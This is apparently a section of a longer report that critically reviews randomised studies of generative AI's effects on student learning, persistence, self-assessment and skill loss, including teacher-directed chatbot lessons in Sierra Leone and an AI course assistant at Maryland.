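Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a gain from an ordinary chatbot. In spring 2025, they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Randomly chosen students could use ChatGPT running GPT-4o, while the others could search the web but not use AI. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

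The AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 SD) and 3.9 points higher on the second (0.21 SD), the latter being less than half a question out of ten. Graders also rated the AI group's later essays 0.24 SD higher, so the benefit probably went beyond remembering a few facts.

Those figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper. The March version put the gains at 0.25 SD immediately and 0.27 SD a week later, and the July version put both at 0.27 SD. The conclusion that students learned more has not changed, but the latest figures suggest that more of the gain fades. The changes between versions are small compared with the uncertainty, since the margin of error for the immediate gain in July ran from about 0.02 to 0.5 SD.

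Cheating may account for some of the immediate gain. In the July analysis, students with AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to a third of those students' advantage. The later test is probably better evidence, both because of the cheating on the first test and because it came after a delay.

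Students in the AI group spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. They most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. Contractor and Reyes argue that students learn when they use AI to explain things and lose the benefit when they have it write for them. This is plausible, but their experiment provides little evidence for it. In July, they classified 49% of AI users as working with the AI, 32% as having it do the work and 8% as doing both. In October, those shares were 61%, 9% and 27%. If about half of the 211 students were in the AI group, 9% of its users is around seven people, far too few to show that these students' gains disappeared.

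Even a larger group wouldn't settle this, because students chose how to use the AI. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out, the students who asked for explanations may already have been stronger or more motivated. To test the idea, researchers would have to randomly assign some students to use AI only for explanations.

The experiment also gave both groups the same time limit, and they spent about the same time studying. Outside a laboratory, students often use AI to finish sooner. Students without AI got about 31% of questions right before studying and 50% a week later, a rise of 19 points. The AI added 3.9 points, so students learned roughly 20% more in the same time. If learning rises steadily with study time, a student who used AI to stop six minutes early, out of 35, would lose the whole gain:

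1.20 × (29 / 35) ≈ 1.

This calculation is rough, partly because the tests had different questions, but students can easily save six minutes by letting a chatbot write a few paragraphs. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a non-randomised study of millions of records from a commercial learning platform, links AI to less time spent on maths problems and less knowledge afterwards. Contractor and Reyes say their result doesn't imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning.

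### Should students study alone first?

Teachers often advise students to think for themselves before asking an AI. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, preregistered a prediction that this would work. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook for a test. One group had only the text. Another could also use a GPT-4 tutor throughout, which drew on the text to answer questions. The third group got the tutor only after reading without it for ten minutes.

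Students with continuous access to AI scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text. Students with delayed access scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, which could be due to chance. Students with continuous access outscored those with delayed access by 0.21 SD, the opposite of the prediction.

That gap isn't firmly established, since its *p*-value is .066 and its confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.42 SD. A simple comparison needs about 400 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.2 SD. Adjusting for earlier test scores, as this study did, might reduce that to 250, but the two AI groups had only 102 and 120 students. The result is decent evidence against a large benefit from waiting, and weaker evidence that waiting does harm.

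Fischer and colleagues think continuous access let students clear up confusion as it arose, while students in the delayed group accumulated questions. They did send a burst of messages as soon as the tutor became available. But the delay also left them with 15 minutes of access instead of 25, so they may have done worse because they had less help rather than because it came later. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a group that has the tutor for only the first 15 minutes.

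The researchers also say continuous access led to more moderate use, because those students sent fewer messages per minute. Most of that difference arises because the continuous-access group's total is divided by 25 minutes and the other group's by 15. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages, 6.1 and 7.0 on average.

The experiment gives teachers reason to doubt that a fixed waiting time helps. It is weaker evidence against advising students to think first, because students with continuous access already did so. They read for an average of 5.7 minutes before their first message, and the enforced delay extended this to 11.2 minutes.

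The delayed group also had no problem to solve or answer to record while they waited, and they couldn't take notes. In Yan's trial, preservice teachers had to commit to a decision before they saw the AI's advice, and this protected them when the advice was wrong. The delayed group's ten minutes of reading is a much weaker form of thinking first. Owen might learn more if he had to write one line of algebra before asking for help, but none of the trials described here compared that rule with immediate help.

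*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) tested a longer delay in a university course on mathematical proofs. Students were randomly assigned to get access to an AI support system early in the course or later. While only the early group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher than the later group's, after adjustment for earlier homework. On a midterm exam without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the later group 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Waiting seems to have lowered homework scores by a few points, with no clear effect on exam scores.

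### Hints and a reason to use them

If students use guardrails only to get through the next problem, a tutor could give them a reason to learn from its hints. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested this with NUMI, a maths practice platform they built for the purpose. In March 2026, almost 7,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, used it for one lesson. A week later, 6,327 of them took a short test without AI.

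The platform randomly gave about half the students an AI tutor. The others had the same videos and problems, and saw a worked solution after a wrong answer. Separately, the platform applied a mastery rule to about half the students, who needed three right answers in a row before they could move on. Copying is less useful under this rule, because a student who gets past one problem without understanding it still has to solve the next.

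NUMI's AI offered help before and after students attempted a problem. If Owen pressed "Help me get started", he might have to choose whether the bracket expands to 3x − 2 or 3x − 6. If he then got the problem wrong, the AI would name his likely mistake and take him through the solution, with a question at each step. Students could skip these questions, but the AI never gave the final answer.

Without AI, the mastery rule nearly doubled the number of problems students completed in the first exercise, from about five to ten, and raised the share who got three in a row right from 30% to 58%. But on a test a week later, these students did not do detectably better than students with neither the rule nor AI. Some may have reached three in a row through luck or by repeating a method they soon forgot. AI without the mastery rule didn't clearly help either.

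The best result came from combining AI hints with the mastery rule. Among students with the mastery rule, 40.2% of those with AI got the test question on the first exercise right, compared with 37.0% of those without it. This gain of about 0.07 SD could be chance (*p* = .065). On the question for the second exercise, the difference was only 1.3 percentage points. The researchers regard the first question as the cleaner test, because AI slowed students down and fewer of them reached the second exercise. The first question is a reasonable test of whether the hints work, but a school also needs to consider what students don't reach because the hints take time.

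In the study, the estimated effect of AI was 4.2 percentage points per practised question better with the mastery rule than without it. This difference is statistically significant, but about half of it comes from a small estimated loss among AI students who didn't have the rule. With the rule, the estimated gain from AI was about 2.2 points per question, which could be due to chance.

There is better evidence that the AI changed how students dealt with mistakes. After a wrong answer, students with the mastery rule got the next problem right 40% of the time if they had AI and 32% if they didn't. The AI group needed fewer attempts to get back to a right answer but took longer, about 8 minutes instead of 5. Part of this improvement is only assisted performance, since students could press the help button before the next problem. The comparison is also imperfect because AI affected who made mistakes.

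Oreopoulos and colleagues also report that AI raised scores by 5.9 points on harder topics but made no difference on easier ones. These labels are puzzling, because students without AI got 44% right on the topics labelled harder and only 30% on those labelled easier. The test questions for the easier topics may have happened to be difficult, but if so, the results don't show that AI helps most when students struggle.

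Practice in a single lesson also had a small effect, so the AI had little to improve. For students with neither AI nor the mastery rule, practising a topic raised their score by only about 5 percentage points per question, compared with a topic they hadn't practised. Even if AI had made practice 50% more effective, it would have added less than 3 points. Several weeks of use would be a much better test.

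### Why did some students gain and others lose?

In the July version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes combined 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments, including some teacher-led programmes, and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. This is encouraging, but a school can't use the average to predict its own result, because the experiments tested very different ways of using AI. The four main studies here differ in almost every respect.

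| | Turkey | Middlebury | Berlin | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | High school | Undergraduates | University | Middle school |
| Task | Solving maths problems | Learning a topic and writing an essay | Reading an economics text | Solving maths problems |
| AI | GPT-4 chat, with or without guardrails | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | GPT-4 tutor tied to the text | Hints and guided solutions |
| Comparison | Textbooks and notes | Web search without AI | Text only | Same platform with worked solutions |
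| Reward | Practice and exam marks counted towards grades | Lottery tickets for test answers and essay quality | €0.25 per right test answer | Review for a state test |
| Time before the test | Same session | Minutes, then a week | Minutes | A week |
| Effect without AI | −0.19 SD (plain chat), −0.01 SD (guardrails) | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD | +0.34 SD (continuous), +0.13 SD (delayed) | About +0.07 SD on one question, with the mastery rule |

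Neither the model, the participants' age nor the timing of the test can explain the opposite results by itself. The Turkish and Berlin tools both used GPT-4, and people also did worse after using the much newer GPT-5, so the harm isn't just due to an old model. Those people were adults, so age alone isn't enough either. Students in Turkey and Berlin both took their tests soon after studying, but one group did worse and the other did better.

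The task is the most convincing explanation, because the same chatbot can take away practice students need in one task and provide extra explanation in another. In Turkey, students were supposed to learn to solve problems by practising, and the plain chat could solve the problems for them. In Berlin, students had to understand a text, and the AI could explain it but gave them nothing to hand in. Middlebury students could have the AI write their essay, but they still gained if they used the saved time to read.

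This explanation remains untested, because no study described here randomly assigned similar students to different tasks with the same AI. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in the effects of AI by discipline, type of task or model version, which counts a little against the explanation. But its task categories, such as solving problems and acquiring knowledge, don't show whether the AI did the work that students needed to practise.

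Rewards may also matter. The Turkish students got credit towards their grades for practice answers, which gave them a reason to copy, while the Berlin students earned money only for how they did on the tests. But rewarding assisted work doesn't always lead students to hand it over to the AI. Middlebury students could also earn lottery tickets for a better essay, and most of them still used the AI for explanations. Such rewards may be more tempting to a teenager in a compulsory maths lesson than to a volunteer in a study about learning.

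The effect of NUMI's AI in Tennessee was small partly because students without it still had videos, immediate feedback and worked solutions. The Turkish textbook group had much less help, yet GPT Tutor's students did no better. Testing them again a week later would have been useful, since a hint that adds nothing on the day might still help students remember the method.

The results also differ on who benefits. In Berlin, the gains came mainly from students who knew less at the start and those who said they were less likely to put off work. In the July analysis from Middlebury, students with the lowest grades and admissions test scores gained least. In the Tennessee trial, the effect did not clearly differ by earlier maths scores. Most of these comparisons split already small groups, so schools shouldn't use them to decide which students get AI.

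Researchers could separate the main explanations by randomly assigning students to solve problems or study a text, and by rewarding either the practice or only the final test. If the task matters more, a plain chatbot should harm the problem solvers under both rewards. If the reward matters more, the harm should shrink when only the final test is rewarded. Researchers could also require half the students to make an attempt before each request for help.

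The final test should also come much more than a week after the practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites a trial by Barcaui with 120 participants, in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. This is only one small trial, but it is a reason not to assume that a gain measured after a week will last until the end of term.

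## Do people judge less well for themselves after relying on AI?

People often do worse immediately after losing access to an AI they have been relying on. There is much less evidence that established skills fade over months, and almost none of it concerns teachers. Results are mixed on whether AI makes people misjudge what they understand. These problems can occur separately. Owen could overrate his algebra while using the chatbot, give up sooner after closing it, or slowly forget methods he used to know.

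### Predicted and actual scores

Calibration is how closely people's estimates of their performance match their results. Suppose Owen practises equations with a chatbot, predicts he will score eight out of ten on a test, and scores five. He has overestimated by three points. A similar classmate who practised alone also predicts eight but scores seven, overestimating by one. Owen would probably have been a little overconfident without the chatbot, so its effect is two points, the difference between the two overestimates.

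Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, made this comparison using 20 reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test. In their second experiment, 245 people answered with ChatGPT and 207 without it. Everyone then guessed how many they had got right, and the researchers promised a small bonus for accurate guesses.

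| Group | Guessed score | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people without AI overestimated their performance by just as much as people with it, although the title suggests that AI caused the overestimate.

The comparison looks worse for AI if we consider the share of mistakes people overlooked. People with ChatGPT got 6.7 questions wrong on average but thought they had got only 2.9 wrong, so they underestimated their errors by 57%. People without AI got 10.3 wrong and thought they had got 6.4 wrong, an underestimate of 38%. Someone using these estimates to decide whether to check their answers would have less reason to check with AI.

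Some of the misjudgement was about ChatGPT. In the first experiment, where all 246 people used it, they thought it would have solved 17.7 questions by itself, but it averaged 13.7. They estimated that they would have scored 11.6 without AI, compared with the 16.5 they thought they had scored with it. An earlier sample without AI averaged 9.5, so their estimate of 11.6 was probably too high, but people clearly weren't mistaking all of ChatGPT's help for their own ability.

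Those guesses were about performance with AI. Teachers more often need to know whether students can predict how they will do without it, and the results on this conflict. In the Turkish maths trial, the plain chatbot lowered exam scores without students noticing. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed their test scores, and in the July version of the paper, the AI users' average estimate was close to the measured gain. But AI did raise scores in that experiment, so students who assumed that it helps would have got the direction right.

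In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems, predicted their score on six more, and then solved those six without AI. Four groups had practised with an AI assistant and one without. The accuracy of the predictions did not differ significantly between groups.

People may also check their own work less while AI is helping. Fan and colleagues (2025) called this "metacognitive laziness" after an experiment with 117 university students, some of whom had ChatGPT's help with an essay. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, ChatGPT raised essay scores but made no detectable difference to how much students learned or could apply elsewhere. Records of the students' work showed that the ChatGPT group monitored themselves less.

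"Laziness" may be too strong a word. A student with a good draft from ChatGPT has fewer reasons to stop and check, and these students didn't detectably learn less. But the experiment had so few students that it could easily have missed a moderate loss in learning. It also measured what students did during the task, not whether they misjudged their understanding.

People may also underestimate how much they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use it on 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. On easy tasks the figures were 20% and 38%, and the researchers found no evidence that AI saved time or effort. A student who promises to use a chatbot "only when I'm stuck" could therefore use it more than they intended.

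### Giving up once the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments with 1,222 participants in all. In the first, adults practised fractions with GPT-5 and then lost access to it. Each experiment ended with three problems to solve without AI. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

| Experiment | Correct, after AI | Correct, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
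|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but anyone with GPT-5 could solve three by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so more people who were weak at fractions stayed in the AI group.

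The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before they got any help. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance. In standard deviations, the three losses are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42. Their average, weighted by the number of people analysed, is about 0.3, lower than the 0.42 quoted for the whole series in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*.

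In the second experiment, people who had used AI got about 79% of the problems they attempted right, compared with 83% for the others, so giving up can't explain the whole loss either. The AI users may have been less accurate because they had practised less.

In that experiment, the researchers also asked participants who had access to AI how they had used it. Those who mainly wanted answers later got 65% right, those who wanted hints got 76%, and those who didn't use it got 89%. The group that never had access to AI got 77%, so those who had access but didn't use it did 12 points better. Declining help is unlikely to have made them that much better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same kind of difference could explain some of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

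*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so the difference may not have been caused by the AI help.

One proposed reason people give up is that instant answers make them expect problems to take less time, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. Another is that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them. The participants also had little reason to persist, because they were paid a flat fee to solve fraction problems. A student in an exam might behave differently.

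Maier and colleagues used similar fraction problems and found a smaller loss that could easily be due to chance. People who had practised with the basic assistant got 62% right on the test, and those who had practised without AI got 65%. This assistant gave a full answer only when someone directly asked for one, and fewer than 40% of its users ever did. The researchers had also told people with an assistant that the test would measure what they could do unaided. A school could give a similar warning for free, but no experiment described here has tested its effect separately.

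A longer trial by Darvishi and colleagues (2024), *Impact of AI assistance on student agency*, directly studied the judgement of 1,625 university students in ten courses as they gave feedback on their classmates' work. For four weeks, software prompted them to improve comments that were too vague or too similar to their earlier ones. For the next four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned students to keep the prompts, lose them, get a self-monitoring checklist instead, or get both the prompts and the checklist.

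The students' feedback got worse when the prompts stopped, which suggests that they had relied on the prompts without learning to apply the same standards themselves. The checklist made up for some of the loss but worked less well than the prompts, and adding it to the prompts didn't help further. The decline is good evidence that four weeks of prompting didn't build a lasting habit. However, every student had the prompts at the start, so the trial can't show whether students ended up worse at giving feedback than if they had never had AI.

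### Do established skills fade?

To show that AI makes teachers lose skill, researchers would need to test how well teachers mark or diagnose alone, let some of them work with AI for months, and then test everyone again. None of the studies described here has done this. Yan's trial comes closest. It tested preservice teachers without AI after two weeks and found no clear difference between the groups, but AI use had been limited to 12 short scenarios.

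Surveys can show how dependent on AI people feel. In *Addicted to AI?*, Jiang and Wang (2026) surveyed 565 students in Chinese teacher-training programmes who had all used generative AI.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| AI has become an indispensable part of my learning | 79% |
| My first reaction to a task is to ask AI first | 54% |
| I give AI even tasks I could do myself | 44% |
| I worry that relying on AI will erode my teaching ability | 44% |
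| I can't be bothered to verify AI's conclusions | 31% |

The last figure is the most worrying, since these students will soon judge other people's work. The first is harder to interpret, because plenty of people would call a search engine indispensable too. "Agreed" here means choosing at least 5 on a 7-point scale. Students passed the survey on to one another, and 96% of responses came from a single province, so the percentages may not hold for preservice teachers elsewhere in China, let alone in other countries.

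A survey taken at one time can't show what reliance does to judgement. Students who already find it hard to judge work may turn to AI more, so poor judgement could be causing the reliance. Jiang and Wang call impulsivity the strongest "driver" of dependency, but getting used to instant answers could also make people more impulsive. The survey also didn't test judgement. To find out whether the 44% are right to worry, researchers would have to follow the same students over time and preferably vary their access to AI.

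The best-known evidence that an established skill can fade comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. Maier and colleagues cite the study as a sign of deskilling.

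The drop is large, about a fifth of the earlier rate. But the study was observational, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could account for some of it. The skill is also quite unlike most teaching skills. A doctor scans live video for something the software would normally point out, which is a bit like a teacher looking for spelling mistakes that software usually underlines. The ability to judge whether an essay's argument works may fade more slowly, or for different reasons.

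*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice records seemed more AI-reliant improved more slowly. The study found no such link among users listed as competitors in two major international contests. Strong programmers may use AI to practise more effectively, or the contests may select people who would improve whatever they used. Codeforces doesn't stop people using AI in its own contests, so a rising score there may not mean rising skill. The study is also weak evidence that skills fade, because the users who seemed more reliant on AI still improved.

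### Skills that people never acquire

AI may stop novices from building a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask a GPT-4o assistant, which could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The "17%" in the paper is therefore a gap of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, but everyone in it completed the second task, while four people without AI ran out of time. The AI group therefore did worse on the quiz despite getting through more of the material.

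The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them alone. This is a concern for preservice teachers, who might likewise learn to spot a weak lesson plan partly by writing some. The AI group also rated their own learning lower than the other group rated theirs, so they seem to have had some idea of what they had missed, unlike the Turkish students.

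Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. Four people who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, almost as high as the group without AI, and worked nearly as fast as the four who delegated. Four people who kept asking the AI to check or fix their code had the lowest average, 24%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the results are more useful for suggesting ideas than for testing them.

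The comparison with teaching has limits. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and the researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible, which encourages people to delegate. A preservice teacher has years to learn and a supervisor who might notice a gap in their knowledge. But these programmers still learned less about the new library despite knowing Python well, so general experience didn't fully protect them.

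### Which skills can people afford to lose?

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Few teachers need to work out percentages by hand when a spreadsheet can do it, and AI may make other skills unnecessary in the same way. Shen and Tamkin partly accept this argument. They left code writing out of their quiz because remembering exact syntax matters less when an AI can supply it. They still tested finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts behind it, because people need these skills to catch the AI's mistakes.

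The same distinction applies to teachers. Becoming slower at writing ten similar bracket problems probably does a teacher little harm. Forgetting why a student might turn 3(x − 2) into 3x − 2 is more serious, because the teacher then can't tell whether an AI's diagnosis of Owen is right.

The harm from weaker judgement depends partly on how accurate the AI is. If an AI marks 1,000 answers and gets 95% right, a teacher who catches 60% of the 50 errors leaves 20 uncorrected. If the teacher's skill fades and they catch only 30%, they leave 35, which is 15 more. With an AI that is 99% accurate, the same loss of skill adds only 3 wrong marks.

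The case for letting skills go therefore gets stronger as AI improves. But checking that the AI is 99% accurate takes people who can mark well without it. Using a second AI to check is risky, since the three models that marked British psychology essays mostly erred in the same direction. An exam board could keep a small group of skilled markers for this, so not every teacher would need the skill. That wouldn't help a teacher at Owen's desk, who has to work out what he misunderstands before he loses interest.

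The argument is weaker for students, because they need some skills to learn others. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* gives fractions as an example. A calculator can add them, but a student who doesn't understand them will struggle with algebra. A twelve-year-old who never learns to add fractions may therefore lack several skills, not just the one an adult would lose by forgetting.

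### When AI improves what people do later

Some people become more skilled after working with AI. Contractor and Reyes cite research in which AI helped customer-support agents learn, and some of the tutors who supervised LearnLM said they had picked up better questions from its drafts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a stronger example, a preregistered trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026) in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy. The participants wrote the responses, and the AI evaluated what they wrote and gave guidance. Their skill improved by 0.98 SD on most measures, enough to move an average person to about the 84th percentile.

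This task is closer to teaching than working with fractions is, because teachers also have to decide what to say to someone who is upset or confused. The participants had to make each attempt themselves before the AI commented, so it couldn't do the practice for them. That probably explains much of the difference from the trials that found harm, but nobody has tested this by giving one group an AI coach and another an AI that writes the responses.

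Maier and colleagues instead left the AI's help unchanged and told people how they were using it. After each fraction problem, some participants saw a short message describing what they had asked the assistant for, what that meant for their own practice, and what to notice next time. It did not include an instruction to ask for less help. People who had asked for a full answer did so again on the next problem 70% of the time without these messages and 56% of the time with them.

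People who got the messages scored about 65% on the test, which they took without AI, compared with 60% for AI users who didn't get them. The difference was statistically significant on the planned one-sided test, but the usual margin of error just includes no effect. People who got the messages also did only as well as those who had practised without AI, so the messages seem to have prevented a loss of skill without adding any. Awarding fewer points for answers obtained with more help had no clear benefit. It made people use the assistant less, but 63% of their requests were still for full answers.

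Messages like these may not be enough for novices. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, also described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, students were much more likely to revise their work after direct advice from an AI than after prompts that only asked them to reflect. The messages in the fraction experiment didn't make people better at predicting their test scores, but they did change how often people asked for answers, and that may have been enough to help.

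## What changes when a teacher directs students' use of AI?

Students seem to use AI much more when a teacher sets aside time for it and gives them a task, but no trial has shown how much the teacher's direction adds to their learning. In Sierra Leone, students made large gains in maths in lessons that teachers planned around a chatbot. In Tennessee, students in supervised practice sessions mostly ignored their AI tutor and gained about as much as students using the same software without AI. At the University of Maryland, few students used an AI assistant that instructors had added to their courses, and final grades in those courses were lower.

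### What direction consists of

Suppose Owen's class has a 45-minute lesson on brackets and one tablet for every two students. The teacher chooses the problem, 3(x − 2) = 12, and writes a first prompt on the board so that nobody starts by asking for the answer. She gives the pairs fifteen minutes and walks around while they work. When she sees 3x − 2 on Owen's page, she asks him about it. Afterwards she has everyone put the tablets away, and the class discusses why the 3 multiplies both terms.

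The teacher decides what students practise by choosing the problem. She also sets the time, so practice doesn't depend on Owen wanting help. Watching students work lets her catch copying, as well as misunderstandings that the chatbot has missed. During the discussion, she can quickly check what students can do without help, though only for those who speak.

### Lessons built around a chatbot

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of lessons much like this one, with 1,763 students in 48 grade 7 and 8 maths classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose about half the classes to use Gemini, Google's chatbot, in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks in autumn 2025. Students could use only Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that mostly responds with questions and rarely gives solutions.

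Teachers started each Gemini lesson by explaining its aims and checking what students already knew. Students then worked in pairs, with one typing while the other took notes and helped think through the questions. A class discussion and a summary followed. Before the lesson, teachers had to write the prompts that students would type first and some unfinished questions for the board.

Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations (SD) higher in maths than students in the other classes, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true gain could be anywhere from tiny to very large. An outside company wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini.

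Google equates the gain over eight weeks to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of extra progress. The figure is so high partly because the conversion assumes that students in poorer countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD in a year. Scores in the comparison classes hardly changed during the trial (up 0.007 SD, give or take 0.18), so the usual lessons may have been fairly easy to improve on.

Students also seem to have largely stopped asking for answers by the third week. Conversations in which they mainly wanted a solution fell from 25% of the total in the first week to 3% in the third, weighted by length. However, a Google model classified the conversations, and teachers had supplied the opening prompts, so the figures may reflect those prompts as much as the students' intentions.

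### Who gained in Sierra Leone

Stronger students gained most. Google's estimates imply that a student who started 1 SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started 1 SD below gained about 0.06 SD. Google suspects that weak reading holds some students back, but its analysis found no clear difference in gains by English reading score. The gap could also exist because the stronger student in each pair did most of the thinking. The researchers couldn't check this, because pairs shared devices and the chat records don't show who learned what.

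The appendix, but not the main text, shows that the whole gain came from grade 8, where it was about 0.35 SD. In grade 7, students with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it (−0.08 SD). That difference is statistically significant, but grade 7 had only 16 classes, too few for the usual margins of error to be reliable.

Gemini may be better for revisiting a topic than for learning it for the first time, which could explain the results for both grade and starting score. Grade 8 students in Sierra Leone revisit the grade 7 topics in more depth. This explanation is a guess, and a few unusually good grade 8 teachers could also have produced the difference between grades.

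### Extra time and a new kind of lesson

The comparison classes had ordinary maths lessons in the same four weekly periods. Their teachers had attended the same one-day training, and many taught both kinds of class. The gain therefore doesn't come simply from extra lessons or from a difference in teacher training.

Some classes may still have had extra maths time. Four 45-minute periods a week add up to 24 hours over eight weeks, yet some classes logged more than 24 hours with Gemini alone. They must have used it in almost every maths lesson or found time elsewhere. Teachers also described students rushing to class, so better attendance may have contributed.

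The Gemini lessons differed from ordinary ones in their format as well as their use of AI. In Google DeepMind's announcement of the results (2026), many teachers described changing from "lecturers" to "facilitators" who moved around the room helping pairs. Pair work and a planned discussion might have raised scores even if students had used a good worksheet instead of a chatbot. The comparison teachers had learned this format in training, but the researchers didn't want them to use it in ordinary lessons.

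Each school also had a staff member who charged the devices and fixed technical problems. A school that copied the lesson plan without this help might lose a lot of time to flat batteries.

Extra study time is a bigger problem when interpreting an earlier World Bank programme in Nigeria, where teachers guided students' use of a chatbot after school. The trial of this programme was one of four that Burns reviewed, all of which found substantial learning gains. Its researchers, De Simone and colleagues (2025), considered the teachers' guidance essential. But if the comparison students went home while the others stayed for more lessons, the gain combines the effects of the AI, the teacher and the extra study. To separate these effects, researchers would need one group with the same after-school lessons but no AI, and another with the AI but without a teacher's guidance.

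### An assistant that few students opened

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) explains the "five-percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use learning software as much as its makers recommend. At that rate, a tool that raises regular users' scores by 0.30 SD would raise the average for all students by only 0.015 SD if the others gained nothing.

The Maryland trial left students to direct their own use of AI. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors in autumn 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose half of the 30 to add an AI assistant to their course websites. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had selected. Instructors could switch it from giving direct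 answers to a tutor mode that guided students towards them.

Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower in sections with the assistant, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 SD, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to university as for other students.

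Students also did less on the course websites. Page views fell by 0.37 SD, active days by 0.51 SD, and participation in discussions, assignments and quizzes by 0.90 SD. Asking the assistant for deadlines instead of looking them up could explain some of the fall in page views, but it can't explain why students missed quizzes.

It's hard to see how the assistant itself could have caused losses this large. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, a 0.29 SD average loss would require each of them to lose

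0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 SD.

That would drop an average student to about the 3rd percentile, which isn't believable when so many users opened the tool only once. Either the assistant also affected students who didn't use it, or something else lowered the grades.

The assistant could have affected students who didn't use it if instructors answered fewer questions because they expected the assistant to answer them, or if its presence encouraged students to use ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues say the wider use of AI at the university matters for interpreting the result. But chance differences between instructors seem at least as likely to explain much of the result. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers could lower a group's average grades, and a few who set hardly any online quizzes could lower its recorded participation. Final grades also include work done at home, so they aren't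 a clean measure of unaided performance.

We can learn even less from the trial about teacher direction, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in tutor mode, and students decided whether and when to use it. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and under 1% were for feedback on their own work. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university is still holding off on a wider release. Whatever the tool did to grades, that's reasonable when so few students wanted it.

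A chatbot can also contact students first. *Let's Chat* (Meyer, Page and colleagues) found in a randomised trial that messages from an older chatbot without generative AI raised final grades in large university courses. Students who got the messages also used support such as tutoring more.

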